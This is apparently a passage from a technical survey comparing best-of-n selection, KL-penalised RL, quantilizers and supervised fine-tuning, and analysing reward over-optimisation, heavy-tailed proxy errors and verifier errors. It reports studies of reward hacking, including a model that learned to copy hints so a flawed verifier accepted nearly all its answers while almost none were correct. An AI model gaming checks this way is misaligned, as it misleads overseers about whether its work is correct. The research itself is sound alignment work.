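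Because only the ranking counts, a huge prize has no more influence than one just large enough to win. If we draw pairs from the gamble's base data and keep the better of each, 70% of the samples we keep played safe. If we instead keep the best of each batch of 20, only 36% did, because a large batch usually contains a lucky gambler. Changing the selection pressure therefore has some of the effect that changing β has elsewhere, and too much pressure brings the over-optimism back.

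De Vries and colleagues found that their method matched GRPO and PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on Search-R1, in which a model answers questions using a search engine. They changed both the source of the data and the learning rule, and attribute the result to the combination, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of attitudes to risk.

Exploration is a separate problem for these agents. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) applies O'Donoghue and colleagues' criticism to agents that learn from examples in their context. It instead builds an agent on posterior sampling, the idea behind Thompson sampling.

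## Best-of-n selection, KL penalties and flawed rewards

Best-of-n selection can get better answers from a model without training it. The developer draws n answers from the base model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Every answer still comes from the base model, so best-of-n looks like a form of conditioning, and some researchers expect it to exploit a flawed reward less than training does. Rewards are flawed because developers usually have only a proxy reward, a measurable score that partly tracks what they want.

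### The distribution of the winner

The best of n scores is at or below some level only if all n scores are. Let F(y) be the chance that one sample from the base model scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In the four-answer example, B and C tie. The formula then gives their combined probability, and choosing at random between tied samples preserves their two-to-one odds:

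| n | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from base | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.00002 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 2.75 | 3.17 |

Many papers have used the formula in the last column as the exact KL divergence. To derive it, suppose that every answer is very improbable and no two tie. Replace each score by its quantile u, the fraction of base samples that score lower. The quantiles of base samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the highest of n has density n × u^(n−1). The KL from the base model is the average logarithm of this density. For the winner, log u averages −1/n, so

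KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 1.84 for n = 16, whatever the reward measures. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. If the base model flips a fair coin and heads scores higher, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely answer. With n = 16 and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied texts but can be far too high for short answers.

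The density also lets us read best-of-n as conditioning. The quantile u is the chance that a rival sample scores lower, so u^(n−1) is the chance that an answer beats n − 1 independent rivals. Best-of-n is the base model conditioned on beating those rivals. This comparison actually takes place, unlike the biased coin flip behind the optimality variable. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the distribution in the same form, as the base probability times the quantile to the power n − 1. It is therefore also a tilted distribution, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Only the ranking of the answers matters, so raising D's reward from 2 to 10 would not change any of the probabilities in the table.

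### How close it comes to the tilted distribution

KL-penalised training tilts by the reward, and best-of-n tilts by log u, where u is the reward's quantile. The two targets are identical if the reward is a straight-line function of log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for a single output with no ties, they are identical only in this case. This requires the rewards to have a maximum and the shortfall below it to follow an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is m, best-of-n gives the same distribution as the KL-penalised target with β = m/(n − 1).

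Real rewards rarely have that exact shape, but the targets are often close. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations, while the tilted distribution with the same KL raises it by 1.92. In the four-answer example, best-of-4 has an expected reward of 1.12, compared with 1.17 for the tilted distribution at the same KL. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy that stays within the KL limit and comes within ε of the best possible reward has a KL of at most ε/β from the tilted distribution. For best-of-4 this is 0.08.

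Yang and colleagues also study long outputs, assuming that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. If n is the exponential of the allowed KL, the two methods' expected rewards converge as the output gets longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on recent ones, and prove that the KL between the two distributions, divided by the length, goes to zero. These results help to explain why best-of-n does so well in practice, but they require many samples. With an allowed KL of 0.1 per token, a 100-token text needs about 22,000 samples.

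Small changes to best-of-n bring it closer to the tilted distribution. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) choose the number of samples at random, as one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method's KL from the base model is at most 0.007 higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same expected reward. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) analyse soft best-of-n in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*. This method draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/β). It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks, and the tilted distribution as n grows.

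### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the base model's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative odds. Its output distribution is the filtered distribution for the event "the score is in the top q". With q = 0.2 in the four-answer example, D makes up 0.05 of the top 0.2, and B and C make up the rest. The quantilizer therefore gives D with probability 0.25, B with 0.50 and C with 0.25.

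Suppose outputs may have hidden costs, and we know nothing about which outputs have them. To be cautious, we require the new policy's expected cost to be at most t times the base model's for every possible non-negative cost function. Jessica Taylor proved in 2015 that, of all the policies that satisfy this, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected score. Lawrence Chan quoted the theorem in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022).

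The proof is short. The cost might fall entirely on one output, so no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of t. If no probability rises by more than that, neither does the expected cost. To maximise the expected score within this limit, we start with the highest-scoring output, multiply its probability by t, and do the same down the ranking until the new probabilities add up to one, which happens after a fraction 1/t of the base distribution.

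Best-of-n satisfies the same limit with t = n, because an output with base probability p appears among n samples with probability at most np. It selects less strongly than a quantilizer with the same limit. Best-of-16 outputs average the 94.1st percentile with a KL of 1.84, while a quantilizer with q = 1/16 averages the 96.9th percentile with a KL of 2.77. A tilted distribution has no such limit unless the rewards are bounded.

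### The argument for filtering

In the post, Shlegeris wrote that RLHF didn't seem more dangerous than prompting a model or filtering its outputs. The researcher known as davidad disagreed, in four steps:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, raters prefer an impressive-looking confabulation to "I don't know".
2. In internet text, the features that impress raters correlate with the ones they are really after, such as coherence and consistency with other information. A model trained to predict the text preserves some of these correlations.
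3. Reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break the correlations in favour of whatever impresses raters.
4. Filtering finished outputs preserves the correlations, so an output that passes is more likely to have the features that the raters thought they were selecting for.

Shlegeris accepted the first two steps but doubted the others. With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning ends at the tilted distribution, and Shlegeris saw no reason for this to generally break correlations more than best-of-n does. Saying which method does worse at a given reward level would require further assumptions about how scores and true quality are related. Shlegeris wasn't fully satisfied with this reply because it relied on the penalty.

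We can make the reply precise. Filtering, tilting, best-of-n and quantilizing all change an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Among outputs with the same score, the relative odds stay as they were in the base model. Let g(s) be the average true quality of base outputs that score s. Then for all four methods,

expected true quality = the average of g(s) over the scores that the method produces

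None of these targets changes g, so in this sense they all preserve the base model's correlations. They differ only in how often they produce each score. Step 3 of the argument therefore can't be about the KL-penalised optimum, but it can still be about what training does before it reaches that optimum.

Davidad agreed that minimising KL subject to the score passing a threshold would be equivalent to filtering, but said that in training, gradient descent would collapse the model's outputs before the KL term had much effect. Chan replied that the developer should then increase the penalty. The small exact experiments on pass-or-fail rewards support both of them, since outputs collapsed under gradient ascent when the penalty was weak, and collapsed much less when gradient ascent started from a policy trained with a moderate penalty.

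### Submodules and correlations

Sam Marks, Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas constructed an example in which training does worse than filtering. The developer wants truth but can measure only persuasiveness. The model combines three submodules. The first produces a normally distributed amount of both truth and persuasiveness, the second of truth only, and the third of persuasiveness only. Three weights that sum to one determine how much each submodule contributes.

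Suppose the weights are a third each, the average strengths are 1, 1 and 2, and all the standard deviations are 1. The base model's outputs then average 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. Variation in persuasiveness comes equally from the first and third submodules, so each extra unit of persuasiveness comes with half a unit of truth on average. Outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 therefore have an average truth of 1.17, and about one base sample in 60 is at least that persuasive. Reinforcement learning that can adjust only the weights puts all the weight on the third submodule. Average persuasiveness is then also 2, but average truth falls to 0.

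The KL-penalised optimum over all distributions does as well as filtering. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its averages without changing its shape or correlations. With β = 0.22, average persuasiveness rises to 2 and average truth to 1.17. The trained model does worse because no choice of weights can produce this distribution. Marks noted that, for this reason, adding a small KL penalty wouldn't make much difference.

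Paul Christiano gave the same diagnosis. The model has to trade truth against persuasiveness because the weights sum to one, while filtering avoids the trade-off by generating many samples and picking the best. With a KL penalty, Christiano argued, such a capability limit is the only way to get the mismatch. Without one, the comparison depends on the details of gradient descent, and Christiano wasn't sure which method would come out ahead. Marks thought that the fixed form of the submodules mattered more than the sum of the weights, and doubted that a real network could match the tilted distribution very well. (Limited model classes also contributed to the collapse under pass-or-fail rewards.)

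Marks gave little weight to the example as an account of real RLHF, because best-of-n also over-optimises in practice and the example doesn't explain why. The example mainly illustrates the intuition that training amplifies whatever *causes* high scores, while filtering also selects for whatever is merely correlated with them.

Erik Jenner put that intuition more simply. Suppose the score X and the true quality Y are normally distributed and positively correlated. If we draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, its Y will usually be high too. If we instead change the distribution's parameters until a typical X is that high, the effect on Y depends on which parameters we change. Raising only the mean of X doesn't improve Y at all.

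The penalty does discourage that shift. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.5. The best of 1,000 samples has an X about 3.24 standard deviations above average and a Y about 1.62 above. Moving both averages by these amounts gives a KL of 5.25 from the base distribution, while moving only X gives 7.00. An optimiser that can do either will therefore preserve the correlation if KL is penalised. Without a penalty, both shifts earn the same reward, so the objective does not favour the one that helps by raising Y.

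Jenner also questioned step 4. Strong enough filtering can destroy correlations too, because the relationship between score and quality may reverse at extreme scores. Perhaps filtering seems safe only because it would take too much compute to filter hard enough to match a fine-tuned model. Chan similarly noted that reinforcement learning often finds texts whose log-probability under the base model is below −30, and that matching this by selection would take about 10 trillion samples. Nobody draws that many, and Chan didn't think doing so would clearly be safe.

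### One bad sentence with a huge score

When g(s) is a straight line, as in the normal examples, only the average score matters, so filtering and tilting give the same true quality if they reach the same average. Chan's example is an exception. It has a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Suppose the base model produces each sentence equally often.

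About 10,000 ordinary sentences score above 99. If we condition on a score above 99, we therefore get the bad sentence about once in 10,000 draws. Tilting multiplies its probability by exp(100,000/β) before rescaling, which outweighs the million ordinary sentences together unless 100,000/β is below about log(1,000,000), or 13.8. That requires β to exceed roughly 7,200. But a β that large hardly distinguishes a score of 0 from a score of 100:

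| Rule | Chance of the bad sentence | Average score of the ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50.00 |
| Condition on a score above 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.50 |
| Best-of-100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 |
| Tilted, β = 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.17 |
| Tilted, β = 7,200 | 52% | 50.12 |
| Tilted, β = 10,000 | 2% | 50.08 |
| Tilted, β = 21,700 | 1 in 10,000 | 50.04 |
| Tilted, β = 1, scores capped at 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 |

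Chan thought setting the KL penalty correctly here was very tricky, if not impossible. The table shows that a developer can make the tilted distribution safe, but only by giving up nearly all of the improvement.

In the last row, the developer caps every score at 100 before tilting. The bad sentence then gets the same score as a very good ordinary one, and the result matches best-of-100. If the cap is 99, every sentence that scores at least 99 ties for the top score. As β shrinks, the tilted distribution converges to the base model conditioned on scoring at least 99, just as it does with pass-or-fail rewards. Capping removes the difference between the methods without changing the training algorithm.

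Conversely, strict conditioning can also produce the bad sentence almost every time. This happens at β = 5,000 if we condition on a "yes" from the biased coin in the control-as-inference argument, where the chance of "yes" is proportional to exp(score/β). So the danger comes from the likelihood. How far a score exceeds a threshold has no effect, and neither do the distances between scores in a ranking, but with an exponential of an unbounded score, one error can outweigh everything else.

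A developer who doesn't know where to put the cap can replace each score with its quantile among the base model's answers to the same prompt, as Balashankar and colleagues do. No answer can then score above 1. In Chan's example, tilting these quantiles with β = 0.01 gives almost the same result as the last row. On dialogue data, training with the quantiles as rewards was competitive with existing methods on the usual trade-off between win rate and KL. But capping also ignores scores that are extreme for good reasons, like those of the rare programs that ran several times faster in the experiments with tail-likelihood training.

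Finite sampling gives some protection too. With 100 samples, soft best-of-n has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning the bad sentence, even with uncapped scores, because the sentence has to be among the 100. A training run that draws 100,000 sentences from something close to the base model has only about a 10% chance of drawing it at all. But once it appears, training with uncapped scores will reinforce it strongly, and it will appear more often in later samples.

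### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a set of theorems about this kind of failure. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In the paper, the proxy reward U is the true utility V plus an error X. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are rare but not negligible.

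If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL. To build one, we pick a large value x and raise the chance of a reward above x to c/x. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL shrinks towards zero as x grows. Suppose the base chance of exceeding x is 1/x². With c = 10 and x = 1,000,000, we raise that chance from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL of only about 0.00015. The policy is otherwise the same as the base model, so if the high rewards come from errors, true utility barely changes.

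For such a reward, the tilted distribution doesn't exist. Its normaliser Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the base model, and a heavy tail makes this average infinite however large the penalty coefficient β is.

If X and V are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as β shrinks. This result assumes independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate.

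They also prove that conditioning fails in a similar way. If the error X has a heavy tail, the utility V has a sufficiently lighter one, and the two are independent, then the average utility of outputs with U above a threshold falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because nearly every output that passes a very high threshold does so through a large error. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, the average utility instead rises without limit. So conditioning isn't safe in general, although it fails more gradually than KL-penalised maximisation. A threshold that 1% of base samples pass can multiply the probability of an error by at most 100, whereas the KL-penalised objective rewards exploiting the error at any β.

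To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 from the base model and raise average reward by about 0.02, a very small gain for such a large KL. Current text reward models therefore probably don't fail in this way, but a reward such as money earned or users gained could well have a heavy tail.

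A language model with a limited context has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are always bounded. But Chan's example is also finite, and a bound of 100,000 gives no protection when ordinary scores stop at 100.

### Selection and training against the same proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and called its score the gold reward. With its labels they trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward continued to rise. With d for the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

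- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy's size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and its gold reward began to fall only at a higher KL. The two methods look similar when compared at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first and later reached a higher peak gold reward. Shlegeris cited this similarity in the 2022 discussion, though not as strong evidence about the long term. Davidad objected that the experiment measures the gap between a learned reward model and the judgement it imitates, whereas the worrying gap is between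 quick human approval and what a team of people would conclude after long deliberation.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues also don't test the tilted distribution, because nearly all of the runs used no KL penalty. With a penalty, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

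Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compared best-of-n with the tilted distribution directly. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and used a 70-billion-parameter model for the gold reward. The proxy reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They approximated the tilted distribution by reweighting the stored responses by exp(score/β), which avoided distortion from training.

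For both methods, the highest gold reward achievable with a proxy grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With exact labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for tilting with the smallest proxies, and 97.2% and 97.0% with the largest. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so more data helps slowly. According to the theory, the allowed KL should also grow in proportion to log M, because optimising beyond that mostly exploits the proxy's errors.

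This is good evidence that selection and tilting respond alike to the errors of ordinary learned reward models. But it can't rule out rare disasters like Chan's bad sentence. A sentence with a base probability of one in a million would probably not appear among 8,192 responses to a prompt, and reweighting the stored responses could not then produce it.

Best-of-n can therefore over-optimise without any training. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest of many proxy scores is likely to be an overestimate. They state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once.

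The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the bottom 90% of proxy scores, 0 from there to the 99.9th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.999th, and 0 above that. The average true reward is 0.90 at n = 1, 0.07 at n = 30, 0.94 at n = 5,000 and almost 0 at n = 1,000,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim does hold for best-of-n if g(s), the average true quality at each proxy score, rises and then falls. In that case there is a single best n, and Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm searches for it using some examples with known true rewards. Aminian and colleagues find that soft best-of-n also reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor.

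### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

With pass-or-fail rewards, no error can get a huge score, so the problem in Chan's example can't arise. But a verifier can accept every correct answer and also some wrong ones, giving them all the same reward. Filtering and tilting both preserve the base model's odds among accepted answers, so wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers under both targets as in the base model.

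Training may not preserve the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, follow the exact gradient of the acceptance rate and work out when this share grows. They find one influence that always favours accepted errors, and it gets stronger as their share increases because more of the reward gradient then comes from them. A second influence depends on how the network generalises. If the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers, the share grows faster, but if they favour correct answers, it can shrink. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when errors started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout when they started at 50%.

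They then tested a language model with half a billion parameters on replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could easily cheat by copying the hint. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

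If the starting model reproduced that mixture, about half of the outputs that passed the same verifier would have been correct. This is the best support so far for davidad's third step, because the training changed a balance that filtering would have preserved. The KL-penalised target also preserves the balance, so it can't be the cause. One plausible reason is that copying works the same way on every prompt, so reinforcing it on one prompt strengthens it on the others, while applying the rules correctly takes different work each time.

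Moya and colleagues also prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, even a complete record of the training run cannot reveal the accepted errors, because the same record would arise if every accepted answer were correct. For the same reason, no correction that uses only this record, including a penalty on how far the policy moves, can guarantee fewer errors without also risking the loss of correct answers. Filtering has the same limitation, since it would keep the copied hints at their original rate however many samples the developer drew.

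Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to see whether they are actually correct, then adjust each training update to make the known errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. On the test, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a quarter were audited.

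## Different training methods aimed at the same target

Suppose a developer's target is the base model conditioned on being correct. The developer could train the model to imitate the base model's correct answers, or train it on all the answers, labelled with feedback, and later ask for answers that fit the good label. The developer could also use online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own fresh attempts. With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a small KL penalty, all three methods lead to almost the same distribution on the training prompts, but in practice the resulting models often differ.

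### Stopping at the same accuracy

Suppose again that a verifier rejects A and accepts B, C and D, so the target gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Training the model to copy the accepted samples eventually produces these proportions. Following the reward gradient, as we saw, instead increases B's probability relative to C and D until B dominates.

If the policy has one adjustable score per answer and we stop each method when 90% of its answers are correct, we get:

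| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying filtered samples | 10% | 57% | 26% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 10% | 67% | 18% | 5% |

When a network can't represent the target, the two methods also approximate it differently, because imitating samples from the target minimises forward KL and penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. Even a perfect match on the training prompts doesn't determine how the model behaves on other prompts.

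### Changing the rules after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested models on prompts that differed from those used in training. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to copy given answers.) They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions during training but had to give relative ones, such as "left", in the test.

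These are the success rates under the changed rules, counted per step for navigation:

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

"Use the values stated in the prompt" and "a jack is worth 10" give the same answers on every training prompt, so a target defined on those prompts can't distinguish between them. Reinforcement learning seems to have preserved the model's tendency to use the stated values, while supervised training seems to have weakened it.

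But the experiment doesn't isolate the training method. Reinforcement learning reweighted the model's own attempts, while the supervised run copied a fixed dataset, so the targets differed on the training prompts too.

Later work suggests that the data and the length of training explain much of the gap. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary supervised training can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, if the data are suitable. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions that did contain it, written by a larger model and checked for correct answers. Scores on other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and passed the base model's. All three trained models below took 640 update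 steps:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Science | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| 20,480 examples, one pass | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
| 2,560 examples, eight passes | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,480 examples, eight passes, larger batches | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

Eight passes over 2,560 examples took as much computation as one pass over 20,480 but led to a science score 13 points higher. A developer who stopped after one pass could easily mistake unfinished training for a limit of imitation. Good data and a strong base model were also necessary. Low-quality solutions lowered most scores, and weaker models tended to pick up the length of the reasoning without its benefits. Ren and colleagues did not compare these models with reinforcement learning, so their results show that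 imitation can transfer to new subjects, but not that it transfers as well as reinforcement learning does.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared GRPO with supervised training on sampled answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, which raised its average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. For supervised training, they sampled answers from the finished GRPO model and the larger Qwen3-14B. One correct answer per problem was enough to roughly match GRPO on mathematics but not on the other tests. Answers from the GRPO model transferred better than answers from Qwen3-14B.

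GRPO had trained on eight attempts per problem, so the researchers enlarged the supervised dataset. With 39,000 correct answers, the number that GRPO had produced, the gap outside mathematics nearly closed. The gap disappeared when they added 98,000 incorrect answers, perhaps because these contain useful intermediate steps. Training on a dataset of the same size, with 90% of its answers from the GRPO model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, gave better results than GRPO.

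This is good evidence against the general claim that supervised training only memorises, but weaker evidence that the methods are interchangeable. About 71% of the largest dataset consists of wrong answers, so its target is far from the distribution filtered for correct answers. The best mixture also came mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Imitating that model can reproduce behaviour it learned through reinforcement learning, but supervised training alone might not have produced that behaviour.

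Part of the original gap may also come from formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the GRPO model scored 45.7%, while the model that copied one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. That is far below guessing, most likely because the scoring program couldn't find that model's answers.

### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Training on a new task can also damage old skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either by copying supplied answers or by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO had kept more of their old skills.

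To find out why, they built a small task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may name any digit of the same parity. Calling a 2 a 4 is correct, so many different policies have perfect accuracy. When they plotted forgetting against KL(π0‖π) on the new task, the results from all the training methods followed a single curve. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this task and 71% in the language models. The other direction, KL(π‖π0), explained almost as much in the small task (93%), while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

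They then picked the training labels that give perfect accuracy with the lowest KL from the base model. These labels follow the filtered distribution, and copying them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Copying the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a similar result for answers collected during a GRPO run. The model that copied them gained marginally less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more.

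Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from wrong answers explains the difference. They ran a version of reinforcement learning that ignores them, which amounts to repeatedly imitating the current model's own correct answers. This behaved much like GRPO, whereas a method that used wrong answers from an outside model behaved like ordinary imitation. So imitation and reinforcement learning gave similar results when both used fresh samples from the model.

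Shenfeld and colleagues also state a theorem that, with pass-or-fail rewards and under some conditions, policy gradients converge to the perfect policy with the lowest KL from the starting model. This claim is too strong for ordinary gradient steps. In the four-answer example, the lowest-KL perfect policy is the filtered distribution, with a KL of 0.69, but gradient steps lead towards always answering B, with a KL of 1.20. Their description of alternating projections better fits complete rounds of conditioning and refitting. The general tendency they describe still holds in the example, because gradient steps lead towards the correct answer that was most likely under the starting model. Training on an outside dataset could just as well teach the model to always answer D, with a KL of 3.00.

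### Training on labelled feedback

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on all of its answers, good and bad, by conditioning on written feedback. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions, and GPT-5-nano wrote a comment on each answer, such as "correct but verbose". The researchers then put the comment before the question and trained the model to produce the answer that had received it. At run time, they supplied a favourable comment. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

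By Bayes' rule, its ideal form is

π(answer | good feedback) ∝ π0(answer) × P(good feedback | answer)

This distribution is also the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 if the reward is the log of the last factor. Luo and colleagues can sample comments but can't calculate their probabilities, so they train by minimising forward KL, which needs only the samples.

They compared this with copying correct answers and with GRPO, which used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. These are average accuracies on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests:

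| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Copying correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback labels | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Copying correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback labels, then online rounds | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In each online round, the model is asked for answers that will get good feedback, receives new comments on them and trains on those comments. In mathematics, switching from fixed to fresh data raised accuracy by about ten points, while labels and scores gave nearly equal results. Each online round also changes the prior, so part of the gain may come from a more demanding target.

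The near-tie with GRPO also depends on tuning. With one update per batch of attempts instead of four, the labelled method reached only 35.3%, a drop more than ten times its lead over GRPO.

Luo and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, so the prior in their labelled data wasn't quite the base model either. Suppose the base model is right 10% of the time, and the reviewer praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Conditioning on praise then gives 50% accuracy with the base model as the prior and 90% with the balanced dataset.

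The trained model learned what the labels meant. On one mathematics test, it scored 68.5% when asked for answers that would receive fully positive feedback and 17.1% when asked for ones that would receive fully negative feedback. A conditional model can therefore still produce bad answers on request, whereas reinforcement learning trains a single policy to produce good ones.

Late in training, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers higher than the labelled model's, although both were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that their method avoids reward hacking. GRPO's higher scores do seem to have brought no gain in accuracy, but they didn't visibly reduce it either. The labelled method had a feedback loop of its own when the requested comments praised conciseness. Answers got shorter from round to round and training became unstable, until Luo and colleagues removed those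 comments.

### When the optima provably coincide

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to raters' choices, skipping RLHF's first stage of fitting a reward model. It models the raters' preferences using the reward β log(π/π0), for which the policy π is already optimal.

Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express the same rewards and each stage reaches its optimum. With a reference policy, the network must also be able to represent the best unrestricted policies. Sampling from the model adds no new information about what people prefer, because the labels for those samples come from a reward model trained on the original comparisons.

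They then tested this on summaries of online posts. The offline runs trained on the human comparisons with DPO. In the online runs, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The loss and the settings stayed the same. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as judge:

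| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised start | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

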